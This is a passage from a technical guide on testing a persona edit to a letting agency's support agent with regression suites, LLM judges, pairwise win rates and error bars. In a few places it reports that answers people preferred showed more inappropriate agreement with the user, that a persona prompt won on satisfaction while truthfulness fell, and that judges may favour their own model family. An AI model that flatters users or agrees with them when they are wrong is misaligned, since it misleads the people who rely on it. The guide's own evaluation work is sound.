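CASPER outperformed random order at every sample size, by 27% to 49% on these two revisions. Random order is a weak baseline because it uses no results from the new version. With four cases from each of 52 slices, CASPER ran 208 of the 500 tasks before it ranked anything. The researchers did not compare CASPER with the simpler method of ranking slices by the failures in that sample.

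CASPER was also tested only on software repair. Several of its ten features, such as how often the agent edits the same file, have no equivalent in a conversation with a tenant. A support team would have to devise its own features, retune the search and collect past edits with known effects. CASPER's slices might not match the behaviours the team wants to protect.

Running a smaller suite also saves time. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent whose 519-question test took about three hours. It used 287 earlier runs to choose questions and 287 later runs to check how closely a partial test matched the full pass rate. With 200 questions, a random selection was off by 1.79 percentage points on average. The best method, which chose each question based on the answers so far, was off by 1.03.

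They adopted a simpler method, which ranked the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal bands and took the middle question from each. With 200 questions, its average error was 1.40 points. Every run used the same questions, so developers could compare individual answers. Reusing old results for questions whose outcome seldom changed was less accurate than random selection at a similar cost. It would also be risky after a prompt edit, because the edit might make the model fail questions it had always passed.

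She and Lin did not measure how often the smaller tests would miss a regression. A smaller test can estimate the overall score accurately and still miss a regression in one slice. If the agency's emergency slice fell from 50 passes to 47, the pass rate over all 300 guarded cases would drop by only one percentage point, which is less than the average error of the method they adopted. They recommend choosing a new subset after major changes to prompts and running the full test from time to time. The agency could use ten cases from each slice to check drafts, but it should run the whole suite on the final candidate.

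### The agency's suite

The agency settles on 400 cases. The 100 target cases come from complaints and a sample of ordinary messages. The team uses 60 of the target cases while drafting and holds back the other 40. A target case passes if the reply is warm and under 80 words.

The other 300 cases cover the six guarded behaviours, with 50 in each slice.

| Slice | Main sources | Form | Main check |
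|---|---|---|---|
| Legal deadlines | Prompt lines, sampled conversations | Single replies, some in polite and angry pairs | Code looks for the correct time limit |
| Emergencies | Past incidents, model-written scenarios | Single replies and conversations | Code looks for the emergency number |
| Factual corrections | Sampled conversations | Single replies and conversations | Judge compares the reply with the lease |
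| Missing details | Past failures, sampled conversations | Conversations | Judge checks that the agent asked for what was missing |
| Repair form | Forms that contractors sent back | Conversations with a test copy of the form system | Code compares each field |
| Compensation | Prompt lines, complaints | Single replies and conversations | Judge looks for any promise of money |

Nearly all the guarded cases should pass under the baseline. Anthropic's guide describes this as characteristic of a regression suite, and adds that harder cases can join the suite once the product handles them reliably. If the agency releases the new sentence, it can add the target cases to the guarded ones for the next edit. The agency keeps its cases on refusing requests in a small separate set.

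Three of the guarded cases look like this:

- **Emergency.** A tenant writes four sentences about a parking permit and then mentions that the hallway has smelled of gas since morning. The reply passes if the emergency number appears in its first two sentences. The parking question can wait.
- **Deadline.** A tenant asks how long is left to contest a deposit deduction. The invented tenancy record gives a limit of 90 days, ending on 14 June. A second version of the message contains the same question and several insults. The case passes only if both replies give the limit correctly, as a number of days or as a date.
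- **Repair form.** A tenant's first message says that the boiler has stopped working. The second says "It's Flat 4, and there's been no hot water since Monday", which makes sense whether or not the agent asked. The case passes if the test system then holds exactly one form, with the right address, fault and urgency.

None of the three limits length. An emergency reply of 95 words that gives the number immediately passes its guarded case, even though it breaks the new 80-word rule.

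## Grading answers with a language model

In the letting agency's suite, a judge alone grades three of the six guarded slices, and it also grades whether replies to the target cases are warm. Code checks the deadline slice, but a search for "90 days" would pass a reply that says "the 90 days are only a guideline", so the agency has a judge grade deadlines too and keeps the code as a cross-check.

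### From an answer to a pass rate

The judge grades one reply at a time. Its prompt contains the tenant's message or conversation, the facts needed to check the reply, the reply itself and the rubric. Without the tenancy record, the judge would have to rely on what it learned about tenancy law in training. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, used this arrangement for exam questions. Each judge received the question, an answer and the verified correct answer, and returned "true" or "false" in a fixed format.

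A program then reads the verdict. If the judge must also quote the words it relied on, the program can check that they occur in the reply. This check is useful because judges sometimes misdescribe an answer or invent flaws in it, as the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) required the judge to give a quotation for every score.

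Finally, the program calculates the pass rate for each slice under each prompt. Missing verdicts need a separate count. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, the safety filter of one judge, Fanar, blocked the grading of some answers, and a disproportionate number of these were bad. Dropping ungraded answers would then make the pass rate too high. The agency has a person grade them.

### A rubric for the legal deadline

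In the suite's deadline case, the tenancy record gives a limit of 90 days, ending on 14 June. A first rubric might read: "Pass if the reply clearly tells the tenant about the deadline."

Under the candidate prompt, the agent replies: "I'm so sorry, deposit worries are horrible! You've still got a good while, but do send your claim in before the deadline." The reply mentions a deadline, and its tone is clear and kind. A judge could reasonably pass it, although the tenant still doesn't know the date. The vague rubric doesn't require the right date, so a reply that confidently gives 60 days could pass too.

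A better rubric breaks the behaviour into questions with yes-or-no answers:

1. Does the reply give a time limit as a number of days or a calendar date? Quote the words.
2. Does the limit match the record? If the reply gives both a number and a date, both must match.
3. Does the reply present it as the limit for contesting the deduction?
4. Is the rest of the reply free of anything that contradicts the limit, such as a promise that late claims are fine?

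The reply passes if all four answers are yes. The rubric also includes an instruction for the judge to ignore tone and length, which the agency grades separately.

The alternative is a numerical scale, such as "rate from 1 to 5 how well the reply states the deadline". A scale suits qualities that come in degrees, like warmth. For a deadline, a 3 has no clear meaning, and a slice's average could stay the same while a few tenants get the wrong date. The choice of scale also affects the result. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate the toxicity of sentences on four scales and converted all the scores to a range of 1 to 7. Changing only the scale moved a judge's average by as much as 0.93 points. Most of the differences came from a scale running from −3 to 3, probably because its zero reads as "neutral" when it was meant as the midpoint.

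Judges can agree more closely when a rubric's criteria are countable. In a study of emotional-support conversations, Huang and colleagues rewrote a rubric in countable terms, and the spread between the scores of strong judges fell by 85%. The scores of a weak judge, Qwen2.5-7B, hardly changed, so a better rubric can't replace a capable model. Agreement also doesn't show that the rubric measures the right thing. If a warmth rubric counted apologies, judges would agree closely on the scores, but the agency would end up with an agent that apologises a lot.

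### Checking the judge against people

Before relying on a judge, the team has staff grade a sample of real replies with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and then compares the two sets of grades. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of papers on language generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly checked it against human judgement.

The simplest measure is the share of replies on which judge and staff agree, but it flatters the judge when failures are rare. If 90% of replies are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the staff 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *JudgeSense* (2026) defines it as the agreement rate discounted for what two raters would reach by chance:

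κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater passes a reply. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of zero. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Even kappa doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives figures for a task much like the agency's, in which a judge graded a model's answers to legal questions against official answers. Each cell gives a share of all the answers.

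| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and people agreed on 88.3% of the answers, a kappa of about 0.74, compared with 0.88 between two of the researchers grading independently. The judge failed 15% of the answers that people accepted (10.8 out of 72) but passed only 3% of those that people rejected (0.9 out of 28). Its sensitivity, the share of good answers it passes, was therefore 0.85, and its specificity, the share of bad answers it fails, was 0.97. A judge like this would raise false alarms about correct deadlines but let few wrong ones through. Another judge with the same overall agreement could do the reverse.

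Measuring both rates takes more labels than teams may expect. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave an example with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Even with unlimited replies for the judge to grade, they needed about 200 human labels to estimate the true pass rate to a range less than ten percentage points wide. For a guarded behaviour, failures are scarce. If 90% of replies pass, 100 labelled replies contain about ten bad ones, so a specificity of 0.8 differs from one of 0.6 by only two replies. The agency can create more bad replies by changing the date in good ones, though these edits may be easier to spot than the agent's own mistakes.

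The human labels contain errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if a team treats these labels as the truth, it measures the judge's agreement with the labellers, and the labellers' mistakes carry over into the team's estimates of the judge's error rates. Checking the record again settles most disputes about a deadline. Disputes about character traits are harder to settle because careful people disagree about them.

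A judge can also get averages roughly right while misgrading individual answers. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write one sentence explaining what a speaker in an interview meant. Trained raters scored 60 of the sentences, with three raters for each. The judge was the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When averaged by model, its scores moved in broadly the same direction as the human ratings, but they often diverged on single excerpts, especially where the meaning was not literal. Han and colleagues recommend using such judges to weed out poor models and leaving finer decisions to people. Testing a persona edit usually requires a finer decision, because the two sets of replies come from the same model.

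### How reliable current judges are

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested language models as judges, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. On 600 hard exam answers, ten models in six set-ups each graded correctly 96.5% of the time on average. That figure is somewhat inflated, because for 553 of the answers the "correct" grade was the verdict that at least 90% of the set-ups had given. The researchers had to settle the other 47 by hand, and on those, two set-ups that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

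The wording of the judge's prompt barely changed accuracy, but it changed the kind of error. False passes made up 81% of the judges' errors with a bare instruction and 52% with detailed instructions and worked examples. *UDHRBench* likewise found that adding examples shifted a judge's threshold without consistently improving its agreement with people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts because the added detail improved accuracy so little. For a guarded behaviour, the detail seems worth having because a false pass can let a regression reach tenants, while a false fail only adds a few minutes of reading.

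Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. In the exam study, Gemini 3.7 Flash was an unusually lenient judge, and at least 96.6% of its errors were false passes in every set-up. Another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had written all the answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest a bias related to self-preference as a possible reason, but they could not distinguish it from general leniency because they had answers from only one model. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a plausible cause of such a bias, which is that a judge may miss the errors its own family tends to make.

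In a test of a prompt edit, the same model writes both sets of replies, so a judge's constant preference for that model would affect both about equally. But the new persona could bias the scores by moving the replies closer to or further from the judge's own style. Using a judge from another company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers.

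Correlated errors also limit what a team gains by adding judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tried to predict the accuracy of majority votes among judges of the same kind. The predictions were typically off by eight or nine percentage points when they treated the judges' errors as independent, but by less than one when they allowed for shared errors. Varied judges do better, and in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating tasks, averaging the ratings of three different models cut the deviation from human ratings by more than a third. Huang and colleagues found that scores varied about 15 times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge. If the agency can afford three verdicts per reply, it should get them from three different models.

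### Which qualities sway a judge

If a judge rewards warmth when the rubric is about something else, a persona edit can change the judge's verdicts without changing the quality the rubric covers. The largest study of what judges reward is *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026). It collected 50,013 pairs of answers and had 21 judges choose the better answer in each. The judges also compared each pair on 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and factual accuracy. The researchers then fitted a model that predicted each judge's choices from its attribute comparisons. An attribute's weight in that model shows how strongly it helped to predict the choices.

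The table gives the average size of the weight for eight of the 87 attributes, scaled so that the average for all 87 is 1. The last column shows how often two judges who disagreed on which answer was better agreed on which one had more of the attribute.

| Attribute | Size of weight | Agreement between judges who chose different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 5.37 | 92% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 3.94 | 66% |
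| Following instructions | 2.28 | 75% |
| Empathy | 1.62 | 88% |
| Warmth | 1.41 | 86% |
| Conciseness | 1.29 | 77% |
| Factual accuracy | 1.15 | 64% |
| Politeness | 0.82 | 85% |

Harmfulness and correctness have the largest weights, but empathy and warmth both have larger weights than factual accuracy. Judges also agree far more often on which answer is warmer than on which is more accurate. When Cao and colleagues fitted 19 of the judges to one shared set of attribute comparisons, empathy was among the three largest positive weights for five of them. For one judge, Gemma-3-27B, empathy had a larger weight than correctness.

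These weights describe choices between two whole answers, where giving credit for warmth may be reasonable, so they do not show that warmth affects a yes-or-no verdict about a deadline. A fitted model also splits weight among related attributes, so part of the effect of factual accuracy may appear under correctness. The agreement figures count only comparisons that came out the same when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Without that filter, judges agreed on attributes no more often than on winners. All 21 judges were models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama, and none were from the Claude or GPT families.

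A rubric only partly controls the weights, because listing criteria doesn't set how much each one counts. Cao and colleagues gave four judges a rubric naming the six attributes that best predicted the reference choices for each kind of data. Agreement with those choices rose by between 1.2 and 3 points, but one judge's weights moved further from the target. Keeping the attribute comparisons fixed and fitting new weights to labelled examples worked better on the whole, raising average agreement across all 21 judges from 66.5% to 72.0%. The agency can apply the same idea without fitting anything by asking about the deadline and the warmth in separate calls and setting in its release rule how much each result counts.

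### How judge errors distort the comparison

The effect of a judge's errors on a pass rate follows from its sensitivity and specificity. Let q be the true pass rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The replies that the judge passes come from two groups. A share q of all replies are good, and the judge passes a fraction s of them. The remaining 1 − q are bad, and the judge wrongly passes a fraction 1 − c of them. The observed pass rate is therefore

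p = s·q + (1 − c)(1 − q).

Suppose the new persona line cuts the true pass rate on deadlines from 90% to 80%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The baseline's observed pass rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.83, and the candidate's is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, so the observed rate falls by seven points when the true rate falls by ten.

When the judge is equally accurate on both prompts, every true difference shrinks by the same factor, s + c − 1, which is 0.7 here. The direction stays right as long as the judge is better than chance, and the team can allow for the shrinkage. If the agency's margin is five points, it should fail the edit when the observed fall exceeds 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts its threshold in a similar way, using error rates from a small labelled set. Lee and colleagues instead correct the observed rate:

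q = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

This turns 83% and 76% back into 90% and 80%.

Now suppose the warmer prose makes bad replies more convincing, so the judge's specificity falls to 0.6 for the candidate only. The candidate's observed rate becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.80.

| Judge | Baseline, truly 90% | Candidate, truly 80% | Observed fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
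| Specificity 0.8 on both | 83% | 76% | 7 points |
| Specificity 0.8 on the baseline, 0.6 on the candidate | 83% | 80% | 3 points |
| Specificity 0.8 on the baseline, 0.45 on the candidate | 83% | 83% | none |

At 0.6, the observed fall is within even the adjusted margin of 3.5 points, so the edit passes. At 0.45, no fall is observed, and below that the regression would look like an improvement.

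Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an example of the opposite mistake. A new version raises the true pass rate by two points, to 65%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the old version's answers, but its sensitivity falls to 0.87 on the new version's. The measured pass rate therefore drops by 0.25 points. Adding test cases makes this wrong figure more precise but doesn't correct it.

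An error that differs between the prompts is the greater danger in persona tests because the edit changes the thing that may mislead the judge. It also favours release, because the warmth that raises the target score can hide the missing deadlines. A team that validated its judge on the baseline's replies will not notice the error. If the agency applied Lee and colleagues' correction to the candidate's 80% with the old specificity of 0.8, it would get 86%, which is six points too high. Their method allows for a change in the share of good answers, but its main version assumes that the judge treats good and bad answers as it did in the labelled sample. The specificities of 0.6 and 0.45 are invented, and none of these studies measured a judge before and after a warmth edit, so the agency has to measure the change in its own judge's error rates.

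### Grading both prompts fairly

The agency mixes the two sets of replies and removes any label showing which prompt produced them. This prevents a judge from favouring a reply because it is marked "new", but the judge can still see the warm style. To check the deadline, a second call can grade only the sentences that the first call quoted, without the sympathetic opening. The agency still needs to check the whole reply, in case another sentence contradicts the date.

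The same judge grades both sets of answers, with the same model version, settings and rubric. If someone improves the rubric halfway through, the agency grades all the answers again.

Staff then label a fresh sample of replies from both prompts, including as many bad ones as they can find, and calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each prompt separately. Schultzberg recommends human labels from both versions because they can be used to estimate, or at least bound, the difference in the judge's errors. If specificity is clearly lower for the candidate, the agency corrects each prompt's pass rate using that prompt's error rates, or has people grade that slice.

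The agency also keeps the baseline's replies and scores, so that it can regrade the replies whenever the judge changes. If it switched to a stricter judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, a candidate exactly as good as the baseline, at a true 90%, would score 72.5%. That would look like a regression of more than ten points if the agency compared it with the 83% the old judge gave the baseline.

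## Comparing the old and new prompts side by side

Two replies about a broken boiler can both pass a warmth rubric even though most tenants would prefer one of them. In a side-by-side comparison, the grader picks the reply they prefer.

### How a comparison runs

The letting agency runs 300 ordinary messages from tenants through both the baseline and the candidate. For each message, a rater, who can be a person or a judge, sees the two replies labelled only "A" and "B" and chooses between them. Nobody has to write pass criteria for the messages, because the rater only has to pick a reply.

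A judge compares each pair twice, with the replies in the opposite order the second time, and may answer "tie". A reply wins if the judge picks it both times. If the two verdicts differ, the pair counts as a tie, a rule that Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, also used. The candidate's win rate counts each tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / pairs.

With 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties, counting each tie as half a win, the win rate is (150 + 30) / 300 = 60%. A rate of 50% means no overall preference. The agency also reports the ties, because dropping them would raise the win rate to 62.5% and hide that a fifth of the pairs had no clear winner.

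The rater answers a separate question for each quality, such as "Which reply is warmer?" and "Which is easier to follow?" If raters were asked only which reply is better, each would have to decide how much each quality counts. In a small study by Cao and colleagues, both people and the judges agreed more often on single qualities than on an overall winner. On 21 cases chosen because models disagreed about them, seven raters agreed on the better answer 58% of the time and on single qualities 93% of the time.

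### Ranking three or more versions

Suppose the agency also writes a version that asks for warmth but sets no word limit. It now has three prompts to rank, and the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, give its formula, in which each version i has a strength θᵢ:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded results. Only the differences between strengths matter, so the agency can set the baseline's strength to zero. If the candidate beats the baseline in 62% of pairs, its strength is about 0.49. If the warm-only version has a strength of 0.30, the model predicts that the candidate would beat it in about 55% of pairs, even if nobody compared the two directly.

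The model places all versions on one scale, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles seem to be rare. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare news summaries by four models. Among sets of three summaries where a judge had a consistent favourite in every pair, at most 1.7% formed a cycle. Each version's strength is still an average, so a version can rank first overall and be the worst for one kind of message.

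### Order bias

Many judges favour an answer because of its position. When Zarei and colleagues required a choice, the judges picked the same position in both orders in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The favoured position was usually the one next to the article, so moving the article could reverse the bias. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compared answers containing advertisements, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31% of the time on average, and the most consistent judge did so 24% of the time. Newer models can have this problem too. GPT-5.2 contradicted itself in 56% of pairs on one set of long answers in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026).

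Order bias also varies widely between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong preference for the second answer in Claude Haiku 4.5. Soumik found almost none in any of five judges, but that test used identical answers and allowed ties, so the right verdict was easy to see.

Replies that differ only slightly are harder to compare. Brocai and Becker had judges compare school texts that teachers had rated for difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict whichever text came first for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the teachers' ratings, but only 66% of the closest pairs. A persona edit is likely to produce many close pairs.

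Swapping the order removes the average advantage of a position. In an experiment in *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when placed first than when placed second, and one gained 25 points. A team that always put the candidate first could mistake this advantage for an improvement. Anand also audited papers that used a judge to compare systems and found that only about 16% reported controlling the order.

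Judging each pair in both orders cannot recover the preferences that order bias hides. If the judge's choice changes with the order on half the pairs, and the new prompt wins 70% of the rest, its win rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 70% = 60%. Order bias therefore pulls the win rate towards 50%, and a weak preference may mean only that the judge was unreliable.

Allowing ties does not always make a judge consistent. In tests by Zarei and colleagues, adding an "equal" option to a question about overall quality increased inconsistency in six of eight settings. One judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, chose "equal" in only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its inconsistency rose from 53% to 70% with the option available when the article came first.

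When judges were asked about one quality at a time, the combination of allowing ties and requiring an analysis before the choice reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65% in every setting. But the judges then named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and most of the rest were ties in both orders. The researchers had no human labels, so the result shows that the judges became more consistent, but not whether they became more accurate.

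### Length bias

In the same study, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs with a decision, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the researchers made the summaries nearly equal in length, the longer one won 57%.

Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, but a judge may also prefer them just for their length. Soumik separated the two effects by padding answers to nearly three times their length without adding content. Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemini 2.5 models preferred the padded answers, GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short ones. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five judges chose the full one at least 88% of the time. The agency can run the same check by padding 50 of its own replies and seeing whether the judge rates the padded and original versions as ties.

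Formatting can bias a judge in a similar way. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. If the new persona line makes the agent replace lists with friendly sentences, such a judge may score its answers lower for that alone.

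People also tend to favour length. In the human preference data behind *JudgeSense*, annotators chose the longer answer in about 70% of usable comparisons.

A statistical adjustment can estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes the version that the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark uses, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. In simplified form, it fits

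P(candidate preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + γd)),

where d is the candidate's length minus the baseline's, γ is the effect of length and θ is the preference that remains. Setting d to zero gives the adjusted win rate. The adjustment can be substantial: in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), it lowered one model's benchmark score from 20.4 to 17.3. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the leaderboard of Arena.ai, which ranks models by users' votes, has adjusted for length and formatting by default since May 2025.

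The agency's edit is meant to make replies shorter, so this adjustment would remove part of the intended effect. The adjusted win rate would describe warm replies as long as the old ones, which the agency does not plan to send. The estimate would also be unreliable. If baseline replies average 150 words and candidate replies average 70, few pairs have equal lengths, so the formula has to extrapolate from pairs in which the candidate is much shorter.

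Changing the lengths directly does not fully solve this problem. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators judged pairs again after researchers reversed which answer was longer, but the experiment still could not separate length bias from real quality, because rewriting an answer to a new length may also change how good it is. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that efforts to reduce length bias in reward models, which score answers during training, could overcorrect and lead the models to prefer short wrong answers to correct ones.

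The agency reports the unadjusted win rate and uses its warm-only version to help interpret that rate. If the warm-only version beats the baseline at a similar length, the gain probably comes from the warmth. Comparing the warm-only version with the candidate then shows what the word limit adds.

### What pairs reveal and what they hide

Comparing two answers directly can detect differences that separate scores miss. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers both ways. Some of the answers came from the same model under different system prompts. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 60% of pairs when it scored them separately from 0 to 100, but called only 4% of pairs ties when it compared the answers directly. The reference scores favoured one answer in 3,662 of the pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally, and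 the direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time.

The same sensitivity can magnify differences that don't matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), irrelevant features that appealed to the judge reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. A win rate also measures how often one answer wins, not by how much, so a candidate that was slightly warmer in every pair would get a 100% win rate from a perfect judge of warmth.

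Most importantly for a regression test, a preference shows which answer the rater likes, not which requirements it meets. Suppose the candidate wins 186 of the agency's 300 pairs and loses 114, a win rate of 62%. Thirty of the messages need a reply that states a legal deadline. The baseline omits the deadline from three replies and the candidate omits it from nine. If the judge had preferred the candidate in all six additional cases and a stricter judge reversed those decisions, the win rate would fall only to 60%. That would still favour release, although six more tenants might miss their chance to contest a deduction.

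An experiment on booking assistants found a similar gap between preference and accuracy. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) simulated 9,000 conversations about hotels and restaurants, changing only the assistant's prompt. One version told the assistant to adapt to the personality the user showed in the conversation, and another also named the personality trait. Two judges scored the conversations and chose which assistant the user would probably find more satisfying.

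| Prompt | Preferred to the neutral prompt | Neutral prompt preferred | Truthfulness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | – | 4.71 |
| Adapt to the user's behaviour | 60% | 35% | 4.61 |
| Adapt to a named trait | 57% | 39% | 4.54 |

Truthfulness fell by a small but statistically significant amount on average, and by more for some users. With users open to new experiences, the prompt that named the trait won 82% of comparisons while truthfulness fell from 4.56 to 3.95. However, the first adaptive prompt improved how well the final booking met the user's requirements. The users were simulated, but the result shows that a prompt can win on satisfaction while the assistant makes more unsupported claims.

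People can also prefer answers that fail to correct them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined public collections of paired answers. In every collection, three different judges all found more inappropriate agreement with the user in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. A win rate is therefore poor evidence that the support agent still corrects a tenant who has misread the lease.

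### Model judges, ordinary users and trained raters

Raters often disagree about which answer is better, so we need to compare how often a judge agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues had two crowd workers compare each of 175 pairs. The judges matched a worker's choice 59% of the time, while the workers matched each other 47% of the time. Without ties, the figures were 76% and 65%.

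In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two evaluators without clinical training chose the same answer for 110 of 120 questions. The automated judges agreed with the evaluators less often than the two evaluators agreed with each other. The difference in format may explain part of the gap, because the evaluators compared pairs of answers while the judges mostly scored answers one at a time.

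In *MindTailor*, Han, Cho and Bak (2026) used an LLM judge, experts and users to compare systems that write emotional support for people posting online. The judge, GPT-4o mini, preferred their system to a rival in 85% of pairs. Five evaluators with graduate training in psychology ranked the two almost level, at 2.12 and 2.14 on average among four systems, where 1 is best. Fifty people who judged replies to their own posts saw a clearer difference, with average ranks of 2.04 and 2.58. The judge favoured the same system as the users, but its win rate would have been a poor guide to how close the two were in the experts' rankings.

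Ordinary raters can also miss behaviour that experts notice. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) used system prompts to make GPT-5.6 reply to distressed people as either a close friend or a therapist. The friend persona was more likely to endorse the person's view of events, and the therapist persona was more likely to offer another view. Ordinary raters found the two about equally helpful, averaging 2.87 and 2.78 on a 0–4 scale. They also missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both clinically trained raters had marked, even though the rubric covered endorsement.

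The table gives the agreement between groups as a weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement.

| Raters compared | Comforting | Offering another view | Endorsing the writer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert and the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Each of two judges and the experts' average | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Ordinary raters' average and the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

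The model judges came closer to the experts than ordinary raters did on all three behaviours. This does not make them better than an expert, because an average of two ratings is steadier than either one. The sample was also small, with about 60 replies. Although the judges rated single replies, the results suggest that a model with a specific rubric can detect behaviour that an untrained person's general impression misses.

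The three sources suit different questions. Ordinary users can best tell whether a reply feels cold, especially when it answers their own message, but the agency can get tenants' own reactions at scale only from a live experiment. Trained staff know what a reply must contain. A judge can cover hundreds of pairs if the agency has checked its choices against people's.

### Dividing the work

The agency uses side-by-side comparison to test the target behaviour. A judge compares each pair of replies for warmth in both orders, staff compare a sample of the same pairs, and code counts the words. The agency's release rule can then require a minimum win rate for warmth instead of a rise in the share of warm replies, while keeping the 80-word check.

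The six guarded behaviours keep their margins and pass/fail checks, so a warm opening cannot make up for a missing deadline. The agency also runs the deadline check on replies from the side-by-side comparison, and staff read every pair in which the candidate won but omitted a deadline that the baseline gave.

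## Telling a real regression from chance

The letting agency runs its 300 guarded cases once under each prompt. The baseline passes 264 of them and the candidate passes 250, a fall of 4.7 percentage points. The agency needs to know whether tenants would see a similar fall, or whether another run or another 300 messages might have given a different result.

### Two sources of chance

A pass rate varies by chance for two reasons. The model may answer a message well on one run and badly on the next. The 300 cases are also only a sample of what tenants could write, and another sample might contain more hard messages or fewer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two using the variance, a measure of how widely a score spreads around its average. With n cases and k answers to each, the variance of the average pass rate is

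Var = (V + W/k) / n,

where V is the variance between cases, because some are harder than others, and W is the average variance between repeated answers to one case. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score.

Repeats reduce only the W part of the variance, while new cases reduce both parts. In Miller's example, the chance of passing a case is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Doubling the answers per case cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of cases cuts it by half.

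If the agency collects five answers to each of 300 cases, it should average the five answers for each case and analyze 300 results, not 1,500, because answers to the same case are not independent. Closely related cases, such as several questions about one passage, may not be independent either. Miller gives a correction for such groups, which tripled the standard error on one reading test.

Repeats are more useful when a team compares two prompts on the same cases. A hard message tends to be hard under both prompts, so much of the variance between cases cancels out. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the remaining variation usually came more from differences between repeated answers to the same case than from the choice of cases. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about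 11 points for an unpaired test with one answer per problem to detect the difference. Pairing the results lowered this to 8 points, and pairing with many answers per problem lowered it to between 2 and 4.

Wang expects even larger gains when the two models are similar, as a baseline and candidate that run on the same model usually should be. But all of Wang's data came from tests of correctness, so the balance may differ for a quality such as warmth. For the same number of answers, new cases are still at least as good as repeats, but repeats make sense when a case takes much longer to write than to run.

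Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to remove the variation between answers. In one of his examples, doing so tripled the part of the variance that repeats cannot reduce, because the model then always gave answers it had only slightly favored. The agency would also be testing settings that its tenants never encounter.

### Running the baseline against itself

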